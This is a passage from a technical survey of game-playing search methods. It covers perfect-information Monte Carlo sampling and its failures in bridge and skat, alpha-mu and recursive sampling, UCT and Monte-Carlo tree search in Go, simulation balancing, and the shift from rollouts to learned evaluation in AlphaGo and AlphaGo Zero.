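Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, argued that even a very large sample of deals would not solve the problem of hidden cards, and they traced the failure to two separate causes. The one in Ginsberg's example is strategy fusion, in which the method combines a different strategy for each deal into one that no player could follow.

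Strategy fusion doesn't always lead to a wrong card. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, point out that two things have to coincide. One part of the tree must contain a choice that is right in some deals and wrong in others, and another part must contain a move that is reliably better. Without line D, the program would overrate line C but lose nothing by choosing it, since C wins as often as A or B. (Perfect information Monte Carlo, or PIMC, is the general name for double-dummy sampling.)

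An overestimate can still do harm in the auction. Cazenave and Ventos give an example in which the dummy holds K J 10 7 of spades and the declarer holds A 9 8 6. The declarer can win all four spade tricks by trapping the queen, but has to know which defender holds it. The solver counts four tricks in every deal, so the program may bid a contract that needs all four. It would then make the contract only half the time, when a contract one trick lower would have been safe.

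### What an opponent's move gives away

The second problem, non-locality, concerns what players can learn from each other's moves. An example by Long and colleagues works like a small card game in which a card is red or black with equal probability and only the first player has seen it. The first player may pass or turn the card over, winning if it is red and losing if it is black. After a pass, the second player names a colour and wins if it is right.

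A program playing second would sample red and black equally often and score both answers at 50%. But a sensible first player with a red card would have turned it over and won. A pass therefore means the card is black, and naming black always wins. The value of the second player's position depends on a branch of the tree that isn't below it, so a search that only looks further down can't determine its value.

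The first player might be bluffing. Long considers a version where the card is red 75% of the time and the first player always passes. Naming black then wins only 25% of the games, while naming red would win 75%. But by always passing, the first player gives up a certain win whenever the card is red. Against best play, the second player can win at most 25% of the games, and naming black guarantees that much against any opponent. Long calls an inference sound if it relies on the opponent playing an equilibrium strategy, meaning one of a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

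GIB's weighting of deals partly accounts for the cards the defenders have already played. But GIB still solves each deal as if every player could see all the cards, so no player can learn anything from future moves.

### Gathering and hiding information

Double-dummy sampling assumes that everyone will know every card by the next turn, so there is no reason to use a trick to find something out. Ginsberg notes that the method never suggests a play for the sake of information, although it sometimes gains some by accident when it puts off a decision. With the spades above, a good declarer would play other suits first to learn which defender has more spades, since that defender is more likely to have the queen. Some of GIB's mistakes on the Bridge Master problems came from not seeking information, but most came from failing to combine several chances, as line D does.

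The method also assigns no value to keeping an opponent guessing. In one of Long's skat hands, the soloist, who plays alone against two opponents, holds the ace of diamonds and the tens of clubs and spades. The soloist must discard one card face down and then win both remaining tricks. One opponent holds the aces of clubs and spades, which beat the tens. The soloist should discard either ten and lead the ace of diamonds. The opponent must then throw away one of the black aces without knowing which ten the soloist kept, and will choose wrong half the time.

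In the solved deals, the opponent always keeps the right ace, so every lead scores as a loss. The program may therefore lead the ten, which is certain to lose.

Long's program Kermit partly avoids this by preferring moves that win more card points when its search finds no way to win the game. This fixes the first hand but can cause a mistake in another. In that hand, the soloist holds the ace of clubs and two low spades and must discard one. The opponent on lead has the tens of clubs and hearts, and the other opponent has the ace of hearts. If the soloist keeps the ace of clubs, the leader may lead the wrong ten, and the soloist then wins both tricks. But the solver assumes the leader always chooses correctly, so it treats the game as lost, and the preference for points makes the soloist discard the ace to secure the ace's points.

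Averaging over many deals would prevent this mistake, because the ace of clubs wins a trick in some of them. But if Kermit had correctly inferred where every card was, it would examine only the true deal and throw the ace away, so better information would make it play worse.

Bridge has similar cases. In one that Cazenave and Ventos describe, the program discards a king because the ace always captures it when all the cards are in view. At the table, the player with the ace might not play it in time.

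Failing to guard against rare layouts can look similar, but it is a sampling error. A layout that occurs once in 100 deals is missing from about 61% of samples of 50 deals, so the program often chooses a play without accounting for it. The layout is missing from fewer than 1% of samples of 500.

### Why the method still plays well

A well-known textbook by Russell and Norvig described a recommendation of this method as one that "no sane person would follow". Long and colleagues, who quote the remark, wanted to know why programs that used it nevertheless played bridge and skat so well. They proposed three properties of a game that might decide the matter:

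- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last available moves all lead to the same result. When it is low, a player can usually still change the outcome at the very end.
- Bias measures how strongly the results favour one player.
- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly play reveals the hidden cards. It is 0 if play reveals nothing and 1 if players learn everything at once.

They tested these on artificial game trees with eight moves, two choices at each, and results of +1 or −1. Each player began with eight possibilities for the other's hidden information, which makes 64 deals. For every combination of the three properties they generated 10,000 trees, and PIMC played two games on each, one from each side, against a near-equilibrium player. That player's strategy came from counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker.

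PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. In such trees, a player nearly always has another chance to win later, as with line C, so the early moves all look equally good. In the plotted settings, PIMC lost up to about 0.2 points per game, compared with about 0.9 for a player who moved at random.

PIMC lost least when play revealed almost none or almost all of the hidden information, and most when it revealed an amount in between. But when play revealed little, random moves also did fairly well, because so much depended on luck. PIMC's advantage over random play grew as play revealed more.

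Long and colleagues then measured the same properties in real games, using random play to reach the final moves. They sampled 10,000 deals of each type of skat game and 3,000 of hearts. Leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was close to 0.6, because every card played reveals something. In artificial trees with these values, PIMC lost about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player and did about 0.4 points better than random play. Scores range from −1 to +1, so losing 0.1 points per game means winning five fewer games in every hundred.

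The loss was even smaller in a direct test in skat. Long and colleagues compared PIMC with a near-equilibrium solution on 3,000 games that were still undecided with three tricks left. PIMC lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal. Only about 15% of games are still undecided at that stage, so the average over all deals was 0.063 points, or 11.3 over a tournament of 180 deals, compared with a standard deviation of 778 for a tournament score. These figures cover only the last three tricks, and the solution method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with three players, but the loss would have to be many times larger to matter much.

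In Kuhn poker, by contrast, two players each bet on one card from a deck of three, and neither sees the other's card until the betting ends. The disambiguation factor is therefore 0, and the leaf correlation is only 0.5. The table gives average winnings in bets per game, including those against an opponent who knows the player's strategy and plays the best reply to it.

| Player | Against equilibrium, moving first | Against equilibrium, moving second | Against best reply, moving first | Against best reply, moving second |
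|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMC | −0.056 | +0.056 | −0.083 | −0.166 |
| Random | −0.161 | −0.130 | −0.417 | −0.500 |

PIMC looks perfect against equilibrium play because it averages −0.056 bets per game in one seat and +0.056 in the other, the same as an equilibrium player. Against an opponent who exploits its mistakes, it loses 0.166 bets per game in the seat where it should win 0.056. The experiments on artificial trees tested PIMC only against equilibrium play, so they don't measure how much an opponent who exploits its mistakes might win from it in a card game.

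Kermit's record in skat is somewhat reassuring. By June 2011 it had played more than 354,000 games on a public server, and Long saw no sign that people had learned to exploit it. Over about 2,300 hands with Eric Luz, a member of a Canadian team that had won world championships, it averaged 836 points to his 739. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so the two may have been equally good.

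Ginsberg argues that in bridge, assuming perfect information is more reasonable for the defenders than for the declarer. The defenders usually have fewer high cards, so each can predict the other's hand more accurately, and they signal to each other. In records of top-level human play, declarers made more double-dummy mistakes than defenders from the fourth trick on. Double-dummy analysis assumes that the declarer guesses right every time and that the defenders defend perfectly, so its two errors partly cancel in the number of tricks. They don't cancel when the declarer chooses between C and D, because only the declarer has to guess there.

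### GIB's achievable sets

Bridge experts often explain a play by saying which layouts they were "playing for". Ginsberg built this into GIB by replacing the number of tricks with a set of deals. A set is achievable if a single plan makes the contract in every deal in the set.

Let S be the deals where West has the queen and T the deals where East has it. After line C, the declarer can succeed in either S or T but not both, while after line D the declarer can succeed in both. The program now assigns the two lines different values and can choose D.

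To calculate these values exactly, the program carries a list of achievable sets up the tree. On the declarer's turn, it merges the lists for the different cards. On a defender's turn, it pairs every set on one list with every set on the other and keeps only the deals they share, because a defender who sees all the cards will pick the better reply in each deal. Ginsberg's program could solve endings with 32 cards in about a minute, but each additional card made it roughly 100 times slower.

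GIB therefore used an approximation:

1. It put the sampled deals in some order and started with an empty set.
2. It took the next deal and checked whether one plan could win in that deal and all those already in the set. If so, it added the deal.
3. At the end of the list, it moved the deals it had left out towards the front and started again.

Each check has a yes-or-no answer, so an ordinary fast search can do it. Suppose one of six sampled deals requires one plan and the other five require another. If the program considers the one deal first, it ends up with a plan that works only for that deal. Moving the other five ahead of it leads to a plan that wins all five. The program also tried to extend a set to similar deals outside the sample, so that its plan wouldn't depend on accidental details of the 50 sampled deals.

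With achievable sets, GIB solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master problems, up from 100 with plain sampling, and 11 of 12 problems from the 1998 world championship contest, up from 5. In ordinary matches between the two versions, the gain was only about 0.1 IMPs per deal, and differences in bidding and defence made that figure uncertain. The problem sets consist of deals that require the kind of play plain sampling misses, which seldom matters in most deals. GIB used achievable sets only as declarer. Ginsberg found plain sampling preferable for defence because the defenders usually know enough about the declarer's hand.

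### αμ search

Cazenave and Ventos designed αμ (alpha-mu) to make a similar repair at any stage of the play. It records a row of results with one entry for each sampled deal, 1 if the contract is made and 0 if it fails. With one deal for each position of the queen, line A gives [1 0], line B gives [0 1] and line D gives [1 1]. Line C gives two rows, [1 0] and [0 1], because the declarer still has to choose between them.

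A collection of such rows is a Pareto front if no row in it is at least as good as another in every deal. For example, adding [0 0 1] to the front {[1 0 0], [0 1 1]} changes nothing, because [0 1 1] is better. Adding [1 1 0] instead removes [1 0 0].

The search looks ahead a fixed number of declarer moves, M, and then solves each deal double dummy. With M = 1 it is the same as plain sampling, and lines C and D both score [1 1]. With M = 2 the declarer must also choose the next card without seeing the queen, so line C wins on only one of the two deals.

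Keeping several rows also deals with a form of non-locality, in which the declarer's best choice after one reply depends on what could happen after another. Suppose a defender has two replies in a position with three possible deals. After the first reply, the declarer can choose between [1 0 0] and [0 1 1]. After the second, the best available is [1 0 0]. A search that kept only the row with the higher average would choose [0 1 1] after the first reply. The defender picks the better reply in each deal, so the program takes the lower of [0 1 1] and [1 0 0] in each place, which gives [0 0 0]. If the program keeps both rows, it finds that choosing [1 0 0] after either reply wins in the first deal.

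In *Optimizing αμ*, Cazenave, Legras and Ventos (2021) tested the method on 10,000 deals in seven no-trumps, a contract to win all 13 tricks. αμ and another declarer played the same deals against the same defenders, and the researchers counted the deals where only one of the two made the contract. The last column shows how many of those deals αμ won minus how many it lost.

| Other declarer | Defenders | Deals with different results | αμ's share of these | αμ's net gain in contracts |
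|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Plain sampling | 757 | 55.1% | +77 |
| Plain sampling | WBridge5 | 687 | 56.9% | +95 |
| Plain sampling | Double-dummy solver | 467 | 64.7% | +137 |
| WBridge5 | Plain sampling | 812 | 56.7% | +109 |
| WBridge5 | WBridge5 | 755 | 42.8% | −109 |
| WBridge5 | Double-dummy solver | 567 | 69.7% | +223 |

The standard error of each net gain is between about 20 and 30 contracts, so none of the results is likely to be due to luck. But even the largest gain over plain sampling is only about 1.4% of the deals. αμ does best against defenders who can see all the cards, as its search assumes. Against WBridge5's defence, it did worse than WBridge5 itself. WBridge5's author suggested that the program, as declarer, partly predicts the defence it would play.

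Plain sampling used only 20 deals per decision in these matches, fewer than it needs to play its best. Cazenave and colleagues therefore also tested αμ with 20 to 320 deals. The success rate of every version levelled off as deals were added, but M = 1, which is plain sampling, levelled off lower than the others. Searching three or four declarer moves ahead brought no improvement over two. With 40 deals, the two-move search took about 0.15 seconds per card, roughly the same as plain sampling with 160 deals, and won more often.

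*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, by Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, also delays the search's switch to perfect information.

### Simulated players who can't see the cards

αμ still lets the defenders see everything. Recursive Monte Carlo removes that assumption by replacing the solver with four simulated players, each of whom sees only what a real player would see. To choose a card, the program deals the hidden cards, tries each legal card, and lets these players finish the deal. Each simulated player chooses its own cards by double-dummy sampling.

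Bouzy and colleagues found that recursive sampling, with 300 deals in the outer sample and 100 in each inner one, gained 0.58 tricks per deal over plain sampling with 100 deals (standard error 0.15). In the 100 deals played, the recursive player took more tricks in 49, fewer in 16 and the same number in 35. This was the best of about two dozen settings, so luck probably accounts for a little of the gain, but several settings with similar sample sizes gained between 0.4 and 0.57 tricks.

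The method is far too slow for real play. With four legal cards at each turn, plain sampling solves about 400 positions to choose a card. The recursive player runs 300 × 4 = 1,200 simulated games, each with up to 52 choices, and each choice requires 400 solutions, for a total of about 25 million for the first card. Even with 100 sampled deals at both levels, playing one deal took 12 hours. Reducing the inner sample to 3 cut this to under half an hour, but the gain fell to 0.19 tricks, little more than one standard error.

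Recursion helped most when the player had no solver. Random trials alone had trailed double-dummy sampling by 2.7 tricks per deal. Adding one level of recursion closed that gap, and the best result was 0.10 tricks per deal ahead of double-dummy sampling. Further levels helped less. In a shortened game with five cards each, two levels gained 0.20 tricks over plain sampling and three levels gained 0.16, and the three-level experiment took four days for 100 deals.

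Ginsberg had tried a similar idea for GIB's defence. The extra computation forced him to use smaller samples, and GIB did about 0.05 IMPs per deal worse.

Information-set Monte-Carlo tree search uses less computation to stop the program from choosing differently in deals it can't tell apart. It deals the hidden cards anew for each trial but adds every result to the same tree, whose nodes represent what a player knows rather than a particular deal. After line C, trials win half the time whether they play for the queen with West or with East, so the value of line C settles near ½, while that of line D stays at 1.

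Bouzy and colleagues doubt that this works well in bridge. If the program uses one tree, it models the opponents' decisions using what its own player knows, so the values at those nodes can't be accurate. If it uses a separate tree for each player, it needs deals that look plausible to an opponent who can't see its cards. In most such deals, the program's own player holds a completely different hand from the real one, so the search spends its time on situations that haven't arisen. Bouzy and colleagues don't test this argument in a match.

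### Bridge programs against people, and MAPLE

In 1998 GIB lost a demonstration match to Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by 6.4 IMPs, but 14 deals are far too few to show who was better. The year before, Chip Martel, a computer scientist and world champion, had predicted that GIB would be the best player in the world by about 2003, which didn't happen. In 2021, Cazenave and colleagues still placed the best programs closer to good amateurs than to professionals, and attributed this partly to strategy fusion and non-locality.

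A program did win a narrower contest in Paris in March 2022. NooK, from the French company NukkAI, where several of the researchers on αμ and recursive search worked, was compared with eight human world champions. There was no bidding, and NooK and the champions played the same deals as declarer against the same computer defenders. NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals. Two equal players would split the sets 40–40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so chance can't explain the result.

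NooK's result shows that a program could beat champions at declarer play under these conditions, but it did not test defence, bidding or cooperation with a partner. In the αμ experiments, changing the defending program reversed the ranking of the two declarers, so NooK's margin might have been different against human defenders.

*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) also tries to combine sampling of hidden information with neural networks, in Phantom Go and Dark Hex. These are versions of Go and Hex in which players can't see the opponent's stones. A referee tells players only whether a move is legal and, in Phantom Go, which stones it captures.

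Both obvious ways to add a network have drawbacks. A program that samples k positions and runs a separate search of N trials on each needs k × N network evaluations, and it suffers from strategy fusion. Information-set tree search avoids the separate searches, but it samples a new position for every trial and runs the network at each step down the tree. The number of evaluations is therefore N times the average depth, which nobody can fix in advance.

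MAPLE samples k positions once and searches a single tree for all of them. When a trial reaches a new node, the program drops any position in which the moves leading there would be illegal, evaluates the rest with the network, and averages the estimated results and suggested moves. Each trial therefore needs at most k evaluations. A second network helps choose the sample by picking the candidate positions that best fit what the player has observed.

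The main network learns from games that MAPLE plays against itself without seeing the opponent's stones, so its estimates don't depend on a solver's assumption that both sides can see everything.

MAPLE won 88.5% of its games in Phantom Go, compared with 59.0% against the same opponents for AlphaZe\*\*, an earlier program that searched each sampled position separately. In Dark Hex, the figures were 82.2% and 67.9%. These are gains of 291 and 136 Elo points. The experiments didn't include bridge or any other card game. Dark Hex and Phantom Go reveal much less during play than a trick-taking game does, so the gain in bridge could be quite different.

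## Why did tree search and learned evaluation displace random rollouts?

Go has no hidden cards, but for decades programmers could neither search it exactly nor write a good evaluation function for it. They used random games to get around both problems.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, which is 19×19 in the full game and 9×9 in most of the early experiments. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group and remove it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, notes that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, so size alone doesn't explain why chess methods failed there. A chess program can stop searching at a quiet position and score it, but most Go positions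 are not quiet in this sense, even when neither player can capture anything.

### Random games without a tree

Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) described Gobble, a program with almost no Go knowledge beyond the rules. The one exception was that its simulated players did not fill their own eyes, which are empty points that a group surrounds. The opponent can't capture a group with two eyes, but a player choosing moves at random would soon fill them in and lose the group, and the game might never end.

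Gobble scored a move by averaging the results of every simulated game in which the player to move was the first to play on that point, at any stage. Each game therefore contributed to the scores of nearly every move on the board. The games were only partly random, because Gobble tried moves roughly in order of their current averages and gradually reduced how much it shuffled that order. After 10,000 games from the empty board, its values ranged from 0.9 points in one corner to 5.3 near the centre, correctly favouring a first move in the middle of a small board.

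Brügmann put Gobble's strength at about 25 kyu, on a scale where lower numbers are stronger. He placed human beginners at 30 to 35 kyu and his test opponent, the program Many Faces of Go, at 16. Gobble was especially prone to making hopeless threats. A threat that wins a large group if overlooked scores well on average, because a random opponent usually overlooks it.

Ten years later, computers could play thousands of random games per second. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004), in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, tested two programs, Olga and Oleg, that used Abramson's older, simpler method of averaging the results of random games played after each legal move. On the 9×9 board, both were about as strong as Indigo, a program with a large store of Go knowledge. Against GNU Go, a stronger knowledge-based program, they lost by more than 30 points per game on a board with only 81 points. On the full-sized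 board, Oleg lost seven games by an average of 83 points.

The programs were weakest at tactics, so Bouzy and Helmstetter added a small minimax search. Their program considered each move and each reply, averaged random games after every pair, and assumed that the opponent would choose the reply with the lowest average. It played slightly worse than the version without search and took far longer.

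One of their explanations is that minimax needs accurate values, and random games supply them only after a great many trials. If eleven moves are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of one point, the highest estimate will be 1.58 points too high on average, because the program picks the luckiest move. Taking the lowest estimate among the opponent's replies gives a value that is too low on average.

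### Growing a tree from the trials

A flat average treats every reply as equally likely, while minimax trusts a few noisy numbers completely. In 2006 Coulom found a way between the two in the program Crazy Stone, and this became Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program stores a tree that at first contains only the current position, and each trial goes through four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the top, the program follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have done well.
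2. Expansion: when it leaves the tree, it adds a new position.
3. Simulation: it plays the rest of the game at random, or with a simple base player.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the totals of every position along the path.

Crazy Stone made a move less likely to get the next trial the further it fell behind the current best. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed the selection rule that most later programs adopted. They called it UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In each position in the tree, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of

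x(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))

Here x(a) is the average result of the trials that began with move a, scored from 0 to 1 from the point of view of the player to move. N is the number of trials that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a gets more trials and grows slowly while other moves get them.

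Take a position with 100 trials so far and c = √2, the value in the original rule for slot machines:

| Move | Trials | Wins | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

The next trial goes to B, although A has by far the best average. If B loses, its total drops to 1.14, and C gets the trial after that. Every move still gets an occasional trial, but the one that looks best gets most of them.

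### Why a growing tree can find the right answer

In the small tree from the start of the report, White's move A loses to one of Black's three replies, while B draws. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, random play gives A an average of 0.67 and B an average of 0.50, and more trials don't change this.

UCT keeps separate totals for each of Black's replies to A. The refutation always wins for Black and the other two replies always lose, so the program soon concentrates on the refutation. UCT's formula gives each blunder only about 5 of the first 100 trials after A, and about 11 of the first 1,000. White's average for A therefore drops to about 0.11 after 100 trials and 0.02 after 1,000. Long before that, it falls below the 0.50 for B, and the program switches to B, the right move. Because the trials play different replies as the tree develops, the systematic error shrinks as well as the sampling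 error.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that this works in general for decision problems of limited length. The error in the average at the top of the tree falls in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of trials, and the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero. The proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Near the end of the game, the rule finds the best move as it would find the best slot machine. The averages one level up then settle, and the same argument applies at each level up to the top.

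They also tested UCT on artificial games in which every move had a hidden random value, positive for one player and negative for the other, and the sign of the total decided the winner. With plain Monte-Carlo sampling, the proportion of wrong moves levelled off well above zero. With UCT it kept falling, and UCT found the right move after about as many trials as alpha-beta pruning needed positions. For trees with B branches per position and D turns, both numbers grew roughly as B to the power D/2. With eight branches and eight turns, that is on the order of 4,000, compared with 16.8 million finished games in the whole tree.

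In real Go that number is still impractically large, so the programs must have played well because of what a partly grown tree gave them, not because of convergence in the limit. Coulom measured the error in such estimates by running long searches of 1,500 positions and comparing each estimate with a later one from a search twice as long. After 128 trials, the plain average at the top of the tree was 3.3 points too low for the player to move, since it still included many bad moves. The value of the best-looking move was 37 points too high, for the same reason that the two-move search had failed. After 262,144 trials, the average was 0.6 points too low and the best-looking move's value was 0.25 points too high. Crazy Stone combined the two, giving more weight to the average at first and to the leading move's value later. The longer search was also Crazy Stone's, so the comparison couldn't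 reveal any error common to both searches.

Crazy Stone won 25% of 100 games against GNU Go with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. The standard errors are between four and five percentage points, so the benefit of extra time is likely but not certain. Crazy Stone lost mostly to long forced sequences that GNU Go could easily calculate, and won through better judgement of the whole board.

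### When the refutation is hard to find

The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* page presents UCT as a way to handle losing moves that have only one or a few refutations. UCT worked quickly in the small tree because the refutation won every time, but it can take impractically long when the refutation looks bad at first.

Suppose Black has a winning reply M, but only with precise play afterwards, so it wins just 20% of its early trials. Another reply wins 70%. With c = √2, M gets a new trial only while

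0.2 + √(2 ln N / n) > 0.7, or n < 8 ln N

After 1,000 trials in this position, the search has tried the winning move, M, about 55 times. After a million trials it has tried M 111 times, and after a billion, 166. Each thousandfold increase in trials adds another 55 tries of M. If finding the precise continuation takes 200 tries of M, the search will take about 70 billion trials in total.

Two such moves in a row require far more trials. If M's winning follow-up looks equally bad and needs 50 trials, M needs about 500 trials to supply them, and the position above needs around 10²⁸. In the example with three replies that all lead to WLL, White's winning moves were also hard to see, but each was only one step from the end, whereas a long forced sequence in Go has many steps.

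A smaller c makes this worse, and a larger c wastes more trials on bad moves. The rule also comes from a problem in which every bad pull of a slot machine costs money, while a game program needs only a good final choice. Coulom made this point in 2006, and Domshlak and Feldman went further in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, arguing that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for such decisions.

### Stronger players, worse estimates

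If the random part of each trial contains too many blunders, a better base player should help. MoGo, a UCT program by Gelly and others, used a base player with handwritten rules for responding to local patterns. According to the *Monte Carlo Go* chapter of the GNU Go manual, MoGo was the first program to beat a professional, with a handicap of nine stones.

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried to replace MoGo's rules with something stronger. They had an evaluation function called RLGO that had learned in the same way as TD-Gammon. It added up weights for small patterns of stones. A player choosing moves with it beat MoGo's rules in more than 90% of games, as long as it played with little or no randomness. Gelly and Silver then added enough noise to make the trials vary, and used this player inside UCT. Each version ran 5,000 trials per move against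 GNU Go:

| Base player inside the trials | Games won | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% | 0.4 |
| RLGO with noise | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| MoGo's handwritten rules | 48.6% | 1.1 |

In the tree search, the learned player did hardly better than random moves and far worse than MoGo's rules. The rules also gave the most accurate estimates without tree search, when Gelly and Silver averaged 1,000 games from each of 200 positions with known results. They concluded that each player is biased towards certain kinds of game, and that this bias can matter as much as the player's strength.

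Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, worked out what the bias consists of. Each move in a trial changes the position's true value V by some error:

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A perfect move has an error of zero. The errors in a trial add up to the final result minus the value of the starting position, because all the values in between cancel. The systematic error of a rollout is therefore

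Vπ(s) − V(s) = the average of (δ₁ + δ₂ + … )

This is the same idea as Zare's "net skill" in backgammon. A strong player keeps each error δ small, while a balanced player may make large errors as long as White's and Black's cancel on average. A perfect player is both strong and balanced, but for any other player the two aims can conflict.

One example is an artificial game of 100 moves from a position with a true value of zero. In the first version, one side loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2. Over 50 moves each, this shifts the average result 5 points from zero, however many trials the program runs. In the second version, both sides lose an average of 0.5 points per move. Single games vary by about 5 points, but the errors cancel, and the average of 30 games is typically within a point of the true value.

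Silver and Tesauro trained a balanced player by adjusting about a hundred weights for small patterns. For each training position, they compared the average result of the player's simulated games with an estimate of the position's true value. If Black won too rarely, they changed the weights so that Black would win more often from that position, and vice versa. A second version balanced the errors over every two moves instead of the whole game. For comparison, they also trained the same set of weights to win games.

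The table gives Elo ratings on two tiny boards for each player alone and for a simple Monte-Carlo search that uses that player in its trials. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games, and a 300-point lead means winning about 85%.

| Base player | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1,031 | 0 | 970 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 816 | 1,234 | 531 | 1,104 |
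| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 947 | 1,159 | 850 | 1,023 |
| Balanced over the whole game | 719 | 1,367 | 658 | 1,301 |
| Balanced over two moves | 720 | 1,357 | 444 | 1,109 |
| Rules from the program Fuego | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

On both boards, the extra 80,000 games made the player stronger and the search weaker. Fuego's rules beat random play easily but gave a much weaker search. Balancing over the whole game gave the best search on both boards, level with GNU Go on the smaller one, but not the strongest player.

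Simulation balancing needs true values to balance against. Silver and Tesauro took theirs from 10,000-trial searches by Fuego, so errors in those searches could carry over. This risk was acceptable on a 5×5 board, where a search can cover much of the game. In practice, most programmers kept adjusting their rules by hand. In *AMAF/RAVE + heavy playouts*, an exchange between Go programmers, David (2015) advised anyone adding an attacking move to the trials to add the matching defence.

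RLGO's evaluation had been nearly useless for finishing games, but it helped when Gelly and Silver used it to judge positions in the tree. Whenever UCT added a position, they gave its moves RLGO's estimates as starting values, as if those moves had already been tried a number of times. MoGo's rules still played out the games. With 3,000 trials per move, this raised the program's win rate against GNU Go from 60% to 69%. An updated form of Gobble's shared averages had already raised it from 24% to 60%.

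### AlphaGo's rollouts

In 2014 the usual advice was still to avoid evaluation. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* said the best solution for Go was to "skip the evaluation process entirely" and rely on sequences of random moves. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Plaat recalls that most researchers had expected play at that level to take at least another ten years.

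AlphaGo still used rollouts, but it had a learned evaluation too. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). It had three main parts:

- A policy network suggested promising moves. It had learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and got 57% of them right.
- A much simpler rollout policy, which added up weights for small patterns, finished the simulated games. It predicted only 24% of the human moves but took 2 microseconds to choose one, against 3 milliseconds for the network.
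- A value network estimated the probability of winning directly from the position. It had learned from the results of 30 million games that an improved policy network played against itself.

The rollout policy can finish a game with 200 moves left in less than half a millisecond. The policy network would need 0.6 seconds, too slow for the thousands of trials in a search. The value network provided the benefit of the policy network's stronger play without running it through each trial. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that one evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts by the policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. TD-Gammon's network had similarly moved work from play to training in backgammon more than twenty years earlier.

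When a trial reached a new position s, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate v(s) with the result z of one fast rollout:

V = (1 − λ) v(s) + λz

The mixing constant λ was 0.5, so each counted equally. The researchers also tried each alone, keeping the policy network's suggestions in all three versions:

| How AlphaGo scored new positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts, half each | 2,890 |
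| Rollouts only | 2,416 |
| Value network only | 2,177 |

The version of AlphaGo that averaged the value network's evaluations with rollout results won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. The version with only the value network was already stronger than any earlier program, and the one with only rollouts was stronger still. The researchers suggested the two methods complemented each other because the network approximated the results of strong but slow play, while the rollouts gave the exact results of weaker play. Their errors were evidently different enough for averaging to help a lot.

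### Why AlphaGo Zero dropped them

AlphaGo Zero had no rollouts at all. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned from games against itself, starting with random moves. One larger network now produced both the value of a position and a probability for each move. In the selection rule, these probabilities direct the search:

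x(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is the network's probability for move a. An untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus forty times as large as one with 1%, so the search rarely explores moves to which the network assigns very low probabilities. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, describe the same arrangement in AlphaZero, the later program that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi.

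The rollouts had become a burden. The fast policy that played them relied on human games and hand-chosen patterns, which the new program was meant to do without, and its skill stayed low while the network kept improving. In training, every move came from a search that was stronger than the network alone. The network learned to predict the moves this search preferred and the winners of the resulting games, and then guided a better search. As its values became more accurate, a weak player's rollouts had less to correct, and giving them half the weight in each evaluation was a lot.

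AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, using 4 of Google's specialised processors against 48. The result shows that a program could reach that level without rollouts, but not how much removing them contributed, because the network and its training had also changed. Apart from the evaluation, the search was much the same. In Plaat's comparison of MCTS and self-play programs, both select moves adaptively and average the results, and the only difference is that MCTS evaluates positions by sampling while self-play programs use what they have learned.

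### Random rollouts in games of chance

AlphaGo's results come from Go, a game without dice. In November 2026 Cohen-Solal and Cazenave published a comparison across eight games of chance: backgammon, Azul, two versions of Kingdomino, Can't Stop, Martian Dice, Shogun and EinStein würfelt nicht!, a race on a 5×5 board where a die roll determines which piece may move.

The experiment used 30 networks for each game, each trained for ten days. Each search method played against an expectiminimax program, covering all 900 pairings of its network with the opponent's, once from each side, for 1,800 matches per game and 14,400 across all games. The programs had ten seconds per move. Scores run from −100 for losing every match to +100 for winning every match, with 0 for an even result.

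The table compares MCTS with random rollouts, MCTS with the network's evaluation in their place, and two searches without rollouts, ordinary expectiminimax and the researchers' own "unbounded" version. The unbounded version follows the most promising line as deep as time allows and samples one dice roll each time instead of examining them all.

| Game | MCTS, random rollouts | MCTS, learned evaluation | Expectiminimax | Unbounded expectiminimax |
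|---|---|---|---|---|
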